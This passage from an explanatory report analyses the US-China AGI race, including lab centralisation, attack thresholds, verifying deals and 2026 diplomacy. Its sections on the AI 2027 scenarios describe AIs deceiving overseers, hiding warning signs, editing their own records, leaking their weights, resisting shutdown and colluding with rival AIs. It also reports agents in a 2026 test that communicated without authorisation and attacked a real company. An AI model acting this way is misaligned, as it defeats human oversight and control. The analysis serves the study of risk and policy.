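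Pooling also gives one developer far more computing power without anyone building a new chip. In *AI 2027*, the President transfers American rivals' share to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a real law from 1950 that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. But *AI 2027* assumes that the other companies' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, in return for a place in the merged project. If they went to court instead, pooling might take longer than the rest of the takeoff.

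When a government merges its country's AI labs, it looks to other countries as if it is preparing to win the race, even if it only wants to improve safety. Forethought warns that a centralised American project might prompt China to centralise too, try harder to steal models, or blockade Taiwan. Private labs can also alarm a rival, but their intentions look less clear because their plans conflict and they spend much of their computing power on customers.

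### The committee in *AI 2027*

In the story, OpenBrain is a private company with a defence contract for most of 2027. After the leak about Agent-4 in October, the White House expands the contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. The White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs down when OpenBrain's employees protest.

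Before the vote on Agent-4, worried researchers tell the committee that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and China is close behind. The chief executive claims to be neutral and proposes more safety training and monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, learns what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure none appears. The committee then gives Agent-5 more autonomy. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share thoughts and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They help catch the separated copies telling contradictory lies, which gives OpenBrain enough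 evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

The arrangement is the same in both branches up to the vote, so state involvement does not by itself decide the ending. It gives officials a say in whether to stop, but they can still make the wrong choice. The story doesn't show how the officials and executives voted, so it is no evidence that officials would be more careful. Public pressure helped bring about the vote to slow down, and it might have had less effect on a company that answered only to its investors.

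### The same decision with three companies

The committee controls only OpenBrain. Early in the story, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind, so a three-month pause would probably leave it level with or ahead of the closest one. In the AI Futures Project's later variant, two American rivals are only one month behind, so the same pause would put OpenBrain two months behind both if they continued.

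If each of the three companies had its own committee, with an independent 50% chance of voting to stop, all three would stop only 12.5% of the time. A single body with authority over all three would have a 50% chance of stopping them all. The chance with separate committees could be lower than 12.5%, because a member who would support a pause by all three might vote against pausing alone. The companies might also break competition law if they agreed among themselves to hold back.

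Competition also has benefits. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's failures, and Forethought adds that they may publish safety research to look more responsible. A national project would have no domestic competitor to play this role. A regulator with power over several companies could preserve these checks and still order all of them to stop.

### One project or several?

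The best-known case for a government project is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that no start-up can manage superintelligence, and expects the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through a partnership like the Pentagon's with its large contractors. He thinks only the government can protect the models from Chinese spies and provide a proper chain of command. A secure lead would also give the project time for safety work. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits.

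Offering the deal when China is sure to lose would be dangerous because China would then have the most reason to gamble on an attack, as in the earlier examples from prospect theory. Aschenbrenner wants the deal partly to prevent a last desperate attack, but to do that, Washington would have to offer it while Beijing still had some hope.

Forethought agrees with supporters of centralisation that a larger lead makes it easier to pause, so speeding up now could allow the United States to slow down later. But the lead grows only if China does not centralise as well. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the merged project. And if the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, it would find it harder to stop at the crucial moment.

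Forethought concludes that the overall effect of centralisation is very unclear but probably harmful, mainly because it concentrates power. *AI centralization and the One Ring* also warns against a single project. It is deliberately one-sided, but concedes that several developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

Pavel and colleagues' RAND report describes eight AGI futures. Centralised development, in which one actor leads, empowers the United States in one future and China in another. AGI development stops in two others. In one, several actors are racing when a serious AI accident leads to a treaty, which both powers secretly evade. In the other, one actor leads and development ends in war. This contrast fits the idea that a single front-runner alarms its rivals more, but Pavel and colleagues chose their futures for their impact, not their likelihood. They also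 count actors worldwide, so they would class a race between an American and a Chinese national project as decentralised.

### Who holds power at home?

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States wins the race, and an enlarged committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, decides what its superintelligence does. American dominance in that ending means rule by 10 to 20 people, most of them unelected. The AI Futures Project calls this an "OpenBrain Committee takeover" in its summary.

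As safeguards, the committee requires all members to approve changes to the document that sets the AI's goals, and it lets every member read the others' conversations with the most advanced AI. As the 2028 election approaches, the committee also gives both major parties equal access to this AI, partly because some members might otherwise go to the press. These safeguards work only while the members disagree. If they all wanted to keep power, nobody outside the project could match their AI.

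*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), also from Forethought, explains why this danger is new. Anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. AI systems could do their work and obey a single leader. A small group could also train AI systems to have secret loyalties, so that they serve the group while appearing to serve everyone. Secret loyalties are easier to hide in a single project, because fewer independent experts can inspect the models.

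A company with the only superintelligence could also plan a coup, so private control doesn't remove the danger. *AI 2027* imagines an executive who fears that the President will make the AIs loyal to himself, and a President who fears leaving them with an unelected chief executive. Each side might use its fear to justify acting first, much as states justify preventive attacks. This is one argument for dividing control before either side can win outright.

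The danger could also spread beyond the winning country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, a work in progress, suggests that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. If that project were national, its rules would matter as much to foreigners as to citizens, but foreigners would have no vote on them.

### A deal or a bid for dominance

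State control makes a deal easier to keep because the government can stop the labs. It also makes dominance easier to attempt, because the government can pool the labs' computing power to try to win the race.

The attack condition, f × r × L > K, can show both effects. Suppose pooling raises r from 0.5 to 0.7, while f stays at 0.5, L at 1 and K at 0.3. The United States can also offer China concessions worth 0.2, which China would lose by attacking. Their value to China depends on how likely it thinks the United States is to deliver them.

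| Control of the labs | American offer | f × r × L | K plus value of offer | Does China attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | None | 0.25 | 0.30 | No |
| Pooled | None | 0.35 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Pooled | Trusted at 20% | 0.35 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Pooled | Trusted at 60% | 0.35 | 0.42 | No |

In this example, pooling provokes an attack unless China thinks the offer is more than 25% likely to be genuine. State control could raise China's confidence in the offer by showing that the President can enforce a pause. But if he can order a pause without anyone's approval, he can also end it that way, so China might trust him more if Congress or the courts could hold him to the agreement.

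Whether a government uses its control to make a deal or to seek dominance depends mainly on its beliefs. If leaders think superintelligence is decisive and expect to keep control of it, pooling makes a bid for dominance more attractive. In the slowdown ending, the President has the authority to make a deal in February 2028 but chooses to race. If leaders fear losing control of the AI, or doubt that it would overcome a nuclear deterrent, they have more reason to use the same authority to stop. Leaders who believe AGI is decisive may also weaken the safeguards on a national project. Some participants in RAND's exercise, for example, wanted to bypass normal procedures.

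A government can have the authority to stop the labs without pooling their computing power. A law allowing it to halt dangerous training at any company would make an American promise more credible without giving one developer a fivefold advantage over China. The verified slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A* also does not combine the labs into a single project.

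## What if the AI systems pursue aims of their own?

Whoever controls a lab controls its AI only if the AI has the aims its developers intended. If the leader's AI is misaligned, the contest between two states has a third party, and if the rival's AI is misaligned too, it has a fourth. Any two of the four could then make an agreement, and the governments might not be able to see one between the two AI systems.

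The governments may not know that the AI systems are pursuing aims of their own, because a misaligned AI can gain influence by giving good advice and doing good research while it waits. If something goes wrong, each government is likely to blame the other.

*AI 2027* describes one way such an AI could arise. OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Except where answers are easy to check, the training rewards claims that look honest, whether or not they are. Agent-4 ends up with the aims of continuing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding a shutdown. It cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects. This is one guess, and researchers disagree about what aims early AGI would have. But more power would help with almost any aim, which is why many of the writers Rendall and colleagues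 review expect advanced AI to seek it.

### How could an AI use the race?

| What the AI does | Ability it needs | What it must hide |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the race to avoid a pause | Research valuable enough to make a pause costly, and some skill at office politics | Its aims |
| Bargains with the rival's AI | A private channel, and a way to stop either AI from cheating | Its aims and the channel |
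| Offers humans a treaty that serves the AIs | Both governments' trust, and the skill to design whatever enforces the treaty | What the treaty really does |
| Provokes or threatens conflict | Influence over military advice, or control of weapons | Its part in a provocation, though not an open threat |

Avoiding a pause takes an AI system the least ability, because the rival's progress is already a reason not to stop. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 wins more autonomy from OpenBrain's Oversight Committee partly by promising untraceable cyberattacks on China and a decisive victory in the arms race. *AI 2027* says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

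Provoking conflict takes more influence, but perhaps not much more. A government relies on its advisers for every number in the attack condition, f × r × L > K. With f = 0.5, L = 1 and K = 0.3, a government that estimates r at 0.5 stays at peace. An AI adviser that wanted war would only need to raise that estimate above 0.6. One that wanted peace could lower the estimate in the same way, so a misaligned AI does not always make war more likely.

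In the race ending, Agent-5 uses fear to gain control without starting a war. It tells the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, including the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. The Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. American commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of military decisions, and both countries build special economic zones where AI manages the factories.

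### The treaty between the AIs

By early 2028 in the race ending, only DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it had the chance. The two AIs have different aims but agree to support each other against the humans.

In 2029 the two governments agree to end their arms build-up. The AIs propose replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose aim would be for both countries to flourish. Under international monitoring, America replaces the chips that run Agent-5. But Consensus-1 inherits the distorted aims of both its predecessors, and no rival AI remains to oppose it. Inspectors could confirm that every chip had been replaced and still miss the deception, because checking the chips does not reveal the new AI's aims.

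The gradual replacement also protects the AIs from each other. If one side broke the agreement when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already ran the new AI, as well as everything the other side had.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American AI is aligned, while the Chinese AI is misaligned and weaker. The Chinese AI agrees to cooperate in return for resources in deep space, and the bloodless coup in China follows. Both governments are therefore deceived by the treaty in the race ending, but only Beijing is deceived in the slowdown ending. A state that fails to align its AI may lose to a rival that succeeds, because the rival can make a deal with the misaligned system.

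### An AI that resists its shutdown

The AI Futures Project has admitted that one flaw in the slowdown ending is that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when humans shut it down. Its later variant keeps the timeline of the original and makes two main changes:

- OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs.
- Agent-4 fights to survive.

There are also three smaller changes. Alignment is slightly easier, the US government responds somewhat more competently, and AI persuasion plays a larger part.

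In September 2027, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its aims. It helps run the company's cybersecurity, and uses that role to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and to cover their tracks. DeepCent's Chinese model, Deep-1, is also misaligned. It evades the company's monitoring, talks to the stolen copy and agrees to cooperate. The two AIs merge into a collective of several hundred thousand copies, in which neither can seize power without the other.

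After a leak about Agent-4, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a model from Elaris Labs, to test each other's alignment. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly concludes that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has already edited its own records, and it draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The White House still decides not to run an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned". In China, Deep-1 encourages experts to believe that Washington shut Agent-4 down because Agent-4 would not serve American dominance. DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, but Agent-4 has already sent other copies to cryptocurrency farms and cloud providers around the world.

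On 5 November, Agent-4 publishes its own weights. It then writes to political leaders in several dozen countries, offering to help them resist American domination. Washington responds with sanctions. It also offers to share 15% of its AI computing power among governments that let American auditors inspect their data centres, and to give its closest allies votes on some high-stakes decisions. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin using Agent-4. Many countries put it in charge of targeting for drones and missiles, and it hacks into other countries' military software.

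On 4 December, Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States has just regained the lead and is tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 advises a deal because the AIs behind the threats fear retaliation less than humans do. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further.

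Agent-4 and Deep-2, as the Chinese AI is now called, estimate they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and much of that depends on humans fighting each other. So they offer Elara-3 a settlement in which humans keep the Earth, Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the last quarter for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, but the other two AIs tell their governments only about a public arms control treaty, which a new system, Consensus-1, will enforce. The world shuts down about 90% of its AI computing power until enough chips exist to run Consensus-1. In later decades, China's government falls, countries join a world government led by the United States, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 take their three quarters of space.

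The variant ends much like the original slowdown ending, with a treaty followed by American dominance, but humanity gives up much more. Five things changed at once, so it is hard to tell which of them led to this ending. Reversing them one at a time suggests that Elara-3's alignment matters most. If Elara-3 had been misaligned, three misaligned AIs would have written the treaty, and the story would probably have ended like the race branch. The variant's main author says he had Elaris succeed partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. If Agent-4 had accepted its shutdown, the December crisis would probably not have happened, but the United States would still have faced a misaligned Chinese AI.

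The peaceful outcome is also fragile. The main author thinks the deal could just as plausibly collapse into a world war, and he chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the original scenario, finds the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

### Would humans and an AI fight or bargain?

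*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies Fearon's account of war to a conflict between humans and AI. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of what they are fighting over. Fighting is worth 50% × 80% = 40% of the original total to each side, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than 40%. Goldstein gives three reasons why they might fight anyway.

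Humans and AI systems may disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy 20% of what is at stake. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to get 56% of the total from fighting, and no split can give both sides that much. Such disagreement is likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Some people may also assume that AI can never be more than a docile tool, which amounts to putting their own chance of victory at 100%. They would then offer the AI at most 20%, and an AI that put its own chance above 25% would prefer to fight.

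Power may also shift too quickly for promises to hold. Suppose humans have a 60% chance of winning a war now but only 20% later, and war destroys 20% of whatever is at stake. Let the present be worth 1 and the future 10. Fighting now is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 11 = 5.28 to humans. If they wait, the AI might give them everything in the present, worth 1. But it would later expect to get 64% of the future by fighting, so it would have no reason to leave them more than 36%, worth 3.6. Waiting is therefore worth at most 4.6 to humans, so they attack. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. A compromise can itself shift power, since an AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker.

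Humans and an AI would find it hard to keep a war between them limited. Human enemies can respect borders, or spare each other's civilians in the hope that their own will be spared. An AI may have no territory or civilians to protect, and its data centres may stand inside human cities.

Goldstein's suggested remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on their growth, and trade between humans and AI systems. During a race, both states would have to agree to limits on growth. He also suggests giving each AI a strong national identity so that AI systems do not unite against humans. That might prevent a secret bargain like the one between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, but it could make each AI a more committed competitor.

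The argument in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* covers only AI with roughly human-level power. A comment on the paper's LessWrong version objects that, for ants trying to survive, learning to negotiate with humans would be only a small part of the problem. Goldstein accepts that his model does not apply when the difference in power is that large. In a fast takeoff, humans and AI might have only months in which they could bargain.

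His model also gives a reason to doubt the settlement in the variant. If the AIs have a 10% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of what is at stake, the humans can expect to keep 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of it by fighting, so they should give up at most 28%, not 75%. Giving up 75% makes sense only if war would destroy at least 72% of what is at stake, or if humans care far more about survival on Earth than about distant space. The AI Futures Project relies on something like the second reason, since Elara-3 is risk-averse and wants to avoid deaths.

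### Can fear of the AI produce a deal?

The two states share an interest in avoiding a superintelligence that neither controls. The race model represents the harm from that outcome as C, the cost of uncontrolled AI. In a simpler example, a safe victory is worth 1, a mutual pause that removes the danger is worth 0.5, and every other result is worth 0. A leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 0.8 × (1 − m) from racing, where m is the chance that the winner's AI is misaligned. It prefers the pause if m is above 37.5%. If misaligned AI is worth −1 instead of 0, the threshold falls to about 17%. The trailing power, with a 20% chance of winning, prefers the pause whatever m is.

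*AI 2027* follows this pattern. In the race ending, China offers its concessions because its General Secretary fears both misaligned AI and an American attempt at regime change. The US President refuses after OpenBrain's leaders ask him, "Why stop when we are winning?" A deal requires the leading power to fear its own AI too, so a misaligned AI has a reason to keep that power's estimate of m low.

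The timing of a deal also matters. If the two governments had negotiated a pause themselves in 2027, it might have protected them, but the 2029 treaty, which their AIs proposed, does not.

### Would the warning arrive in time?

Fear can lead to a deal only if people see the warning signs, believe them and share them with the rival. If each step had a 70% chance of success, all three would succeed about a third of the time.

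In *AI 2027*, researchers see only indirect signs that Agent-4 has aims of its own. When they add random noise to it, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been using its full abilities to sabotage them. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, but such probes also give false alarms. Real systems are also hard to assess. Rendall and colleagues report that leading models can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour as a result.

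People may not believe the signs even when they see them. Policymakers who have never dealt with a superintelligence may dismiss the danger as science fiction, and an AI's good early record can make them complacent. In the race ending, people laugh at safety researchers in 2028 when the disasters they predicted do not happen, but by then the AI is behaving well because it is waiting.

A warning from a rival is even harder to believe. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that its copy of an American model is misaligned. It also thinks there is a 90% chance that Washington would issue a warning if the model were misaligned, and a 70% chance that it would do so even if the model were not, to slow China down. A warning would then raise Beijing's estimate only to 36%. If Chinese experts could check the evidence, and the chance of a false warning fell to 20%, a warning would raise the estimate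 to 66%.

Humans may have very little time to act. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, they probably lose their last plausible chance to control their future in December 2027, three months after the memo about Agent-4.

### What did AI agents do in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Rendall and colleagues cite reports by METR, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get reward.

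The incident makes parts of the scenarios more plausible. Agents cooperated without permission despite measures to keep them apart, and they attacked a real company. OpenAI did not identify them as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

But it does not show that the agents had strategic aims like Agent-4's. According to METR, their main motive seems to have been understanding how the test was scored, a goal tied to the task. Pursuing the same hidden goal across unrelated tasks, or seeking influence that would outlast the test, would be evidence of strategic aims. The agents also all worked on one company's evaluation, and an agreement between rival American and Chinese systems with different aims would be much harder to reach.

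### What if alignment is good enough?

Most AI researchers in a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues thought power-seeking AI probably would not emerge by 2043, though 40% saw at least an even chance. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that same year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

The AI Futures Project's variant offers some reasons for optimism. An honest AI tells its developers about its faults, so they can fix them before building its successor. It also has the advantage of telling the truth when it argues with a deceptive AI, and humans may help it. Competition raises the chance that at least one company aligns its AI. If each company has an independent 30% chance, that chance rises to 66% with three companies. But the chance that at least one builds a misaligned AI also rises, from 70% to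 97%. A misaligned AI can lie and break laws, while an aligned one may have to ask permission before it acts.

Some writers go further and expect a superintelligence to discover good values by itself. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute this, and that an AI could recognise the right values without acting on them.

If both countries align their AI well enough, the contest is again between two states. War, a deal and dominance all remain possible, but the states lose their shared reason to stop. In the example above, a leader that sets m to zero expects 0.8 from racing and 0.5 from pausing, so it races. Successful alignment therefore makes dominance more likely and a deal less likely, unless the trailing power can credibly threaten to attack. A leader that wrongly believed its AI was aligned would also race, and if it won, it could lose control to that AI.

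## Can the two powers commit to a deal?

A deal on AI can fail even if both governments want it, because each has to believe the other will keep its side. How hard that is depends on the deal's terms.

| Deal | What each side promises | What its rival needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | To stop developing AI beyond an agreed level | That no large training run continues in secret |
| Speed limit | To advance no faster than an agreed pace | How capable the best systems are, including unreleased ones |
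| Shared monitoring | To report incidents and perhaps admit observers | That the reports are complete |
| Division of benefits | To pass on some of the income or technology | That the transfers will continue |
| Promise not to exploit a lead | To leave its rival independent, however strong it becomes | What a much stronger government will want |

A halt fails for different reasons than a promise not to exploit a lead. Under a halt, neither side gains a decisive advantage. If one side cheats and its rival notices in time, the rival can restart its own programme, so both have a reason to comply. In the Trust case of the race model, good information about the rival is enough to sustain a pause.

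A promise not to exploit a lead has to hold after one side has become too strong to punish, which is the same commitment problem that is behind preventive war. The United States might sincerely promise in 2027 to respect China's independence, but by 2029 it might have a different president and a superintelligence that could disarm China. China would then have no way to enforce the promise.

### Showing restraint

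Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* looks for ways around this problem by asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. Government intentions may change, and the growth of American power could make any penalty for breaking a promise trivial. A deposit worth 10% of American output today would be worth only 1% of output if AI made the economy ten times larger.

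They consider several ways to back a promise with costs:

- A public promise puts the government's reputation at stake. In their model, an aggressive government keeps its word only if breaking it costs at least as much as domination is worth. Voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and a dominant state would have less need of a good name abroad.
- Spending money to show good faith does not work if the money is gone whatever happens later. An aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an attack, so it would pay too.
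- A deposit that the government recovers only by showing restraint is more promising, if it can be made large enough.

For the near term, Patell and Guest propose combining regular diplomacy with changes to American AI and institutions. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand fuller reports on secret weapons programmes and require consultation before a first strike. Patell and Guest think each measure would probably be inadequate alone, but several together might be enough.

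These measures have gaps. One earlier war powers bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to a quick strike by autonomous weapons. Beijing could also take new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons were close.

Stronger guarantees would need new technology and a large sacrifice of sovereignty. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or a mechanism that shuts down important American data centres after an American first strike. But someone might fool the sensors that trigger these systems, and the rest of the American arsenal would have no such limits. An AI system that respected the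 promise might also help build a successor that did not.

Patell and Guest doubt that their near-term measures could fully reassure a rival that is sure the United States both will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. A less certain rival is much easier to reassure, because each doubt lowers r. Suppose Beijing sees an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 90% chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 90% chance that Washington will then use it against China. Multiplying these gives an r of 65%, just above the 60% at which the trailing power attacks in the earlier examples. If American restraint lowers the last figure to 80%, r falls to 58% and China does not attack.

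The paper covers only American promises. China might need to make similar ones if it moved ahead, but Patell and Guest leave open how their measures would work there.

### Making defeat less costly

A government that could survive losing the race would depend less on its rival's promises. Frelinger and Mueller propose such a strategy, AGI Rideout, which draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. It would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons as they appear. It aims to avoid disaster and keep long-term options open, whoever is ahead.

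Effective defences on the trailing side lower r or L in the attack condition. The United States can start on its own defences without Beijing's agreement or inspections. But it might not adapt quickly enough if a rival went from human-level AI to superintelligence in a few months. Some defences could also alarm the other side. For example, a missile shield that protects against an AI-enabled attack would also protect an attacker from retaliation.

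Sharing the benefits also lowers the stakes, but by shrinking the winner's advantage (W). This helps most when a government fears economic decline. A government that fears conquest would gain little from a share of the profits, because a conqueror could stop paying.

### What can inspectors check?

Each side would need to verify that its rival's known AI systems comply and that the rival has no hidden ones. The second is much harder. Harack and colleagues (2025), whom Patell and Guest cite, point out that negative claims about AI are difficult to verify, such as the claim that no forbidden system exists.

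Chips are the best place to start verifying a deal because they are physical objects that inspectors can count. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes giving them unique identifiers and inspecting data centres and chip factories. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting inspections to the largest data centres and checking randomly chosen chips for tampering, which would protect trade secrets. Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control for years, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not what its chips are computing.

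*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines two ways to check a data centre's computing. Inspectors could rerun a sample of its declared work and compare the results. They could also measure physical signals from the chips, such as power use, to estimate how much computing the chips had done. Power readings are harder to interpret if a building mixes older and newer chips.

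A ban on large training runs would still leave other ways to advance AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would restrict the connections between chips so that inspectors could distinguish training a model from running one. But once AI systems do AI research, running them also advances the technology. Inspectors would then have to know what the models were working on, which their owners would want to keep secret. A better algorithm could also be hidden from inspectors in a short document.

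*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that joint monitoring of everything entering and leaving a data centre would take less than two years to develop, and rates it highly feasible. Inspectors did something similar under START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. Patell and Guest cite an estimate of "several years" for chips that enforce limits themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* therefore recommends that the United States start a dedicated verification project now, before it needs a deal.

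Two governments that ran out of time could still switch chips off. The draft treaty requires this wherever inspectors cannot verify how chips are being used, because it is easier to check that a chip is idle than to check what it is doing. But customers would lose services unrelated to superintelligence, so governments would probably accept this only in an emergency.

### When does cheating pay?

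Suppose the two powers agree to a halt just as the leader reaches the start of takeoff. A secret project would have to avoid attention, so assume it moves at half the normal speed. If an open takeoff lasts nine months, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, the leader needs 18 months to finish in secret. A trailing power seven months behind has 16 months of work left at normal speed, so it needs 32 months in secret.

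Cheating succeeds if the project finishes before the other side can detect and stop it. The table compares a total detection and response time of six months with one of 24 months. The longer figure comes from a precedent in the online essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, in which two years passed between when a defector revealed illegal Soviet biological weapons work and when foreign inspections took place.

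| Length of open takeoff | Time the leader needs in secret | Time the trailing power needs if 7 months behind; 2 months behind | Who can finish within 6 months? | Who can finish within 24 months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 17.6; 7.6 months | Leader only | Both |
| 9 months | 18 months | 32; 22 months | Neither | Leader, and the trailing power if 2 months behind |
| 45 months | 90 months | 104; 94 months | Neither | Neither |

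A slow takeoff would give even clumsy inspectors time to catch cheating, but in a very fast one the leader could finish before a response that took six months. At speeds in between, the size of the lead matters. For example, if takeoff lasts nine months and inspectors are slow, a trailing power seven months behind cannot cheat successfully, but one only two months behind can.

A government will not know exactly when its rival would catch it cheating. Suppose dominance is worth 1, keeping the deal 0.5, and getting caught 0.2. Cheating is then the better choice if its chance of success is above 37.5%. Suppose also that the rival has a 10% chance each month of detecting the leader's 18-month secret project, and needs three months to respond. The leader succeeds only if the rival detects nothing in the first 15 months. The chance of that is 21%, so the leader keeps the deal. If the monthly chance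 of detection is 5%, the chance of success rises to 46%, and the leader cheats.

Better terms can make up for weaker inspections. If sharing the benefits raised the value of the deal to 0.7, the leader would need a 62.5% chance of success to gain from breaking it, and would comply even at the lower detection rate. In a 1.8-month takeoff, however, the leader would have a 94% chance of success even at the higher detection rate, so neither better terms nor stronger inspections would be enough to make it comply.

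### From sabotage to a treaty

Two powers that could not agree at first might reach a deal after sabotaging each other. In one story in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, the leading nations hold one another back through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) until they sign a treaty. Superintelligent AI systems enforce it, and each side can verify that they comply.

Sabotage would have to work about equally well in both directions, or the better-protected country would pull ahead. It would also have to stay short of open war, perhaps for years. The two sides would then have to negotiate while they were still roughly equal, because a government that expected to pull ahead soon would have a reason to wait.

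The last step is the hardest. To use superintelligent AIs as enforcers, the two powers would have to stop sabotaging some of the systems they feared. They would also have to know those systems' goals, or they might sign a treaty that served the AIs, as happens in *AI 2027*. Human inspectors could enforce a simpler treaty, but they would need access to sites that each side had been hiding from saboteurs.

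The essay also describes a more direct route to a deal, in which other nuclear powers discover a secret superintelligence project and threaten its owner until the owner joins a multinational project, housed in a single data centre complex under inspection. In a parallel story, the same discovery ends in dominance because the leader offers token concessions and uses the extra months to finish its project. Concessions prevent dominance only if they reduce the lead.

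The essay estimates a one-in-three chance that the leading project will aim for an outcome in which no nation dominates. It puts the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe at three in four if the project makes that attempt, but only one in four if it seeks dominance. These are one writer's guesses, but they show why someone might prefer a shared outcome even while expecting governments to try for dominance.

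### Diplomacy since May 2026

So far, Washington and Beijing have announced no limits on how fast either may develop AI. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times reported that officials held the first session in September as part of trade talks. Later that month, the two leaders met in Washington and agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for AI incidents (see the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)).

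The channel could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face entered a Chinese power network, Beijing would need to know quickly whether Washington had sent them. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to share with each other. The White House accord is voluntary, so it doesn't require companies to report incidents.

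Chinese hopes for the November round went somewhat further. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the state media account Yuyuan Tantian, called for a shared definition of major risks, deadlines for reporting, and consequences for failing to report. A common definition of "serious loss of control" would be useful groundwork for a later treaty.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

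The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News, but it is unclear whether it took place. The presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Even if they decided there to prepare joint monitoring of data centres, the system might not be ready until late 2028. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, also from The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

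### Who would agree to slow down?

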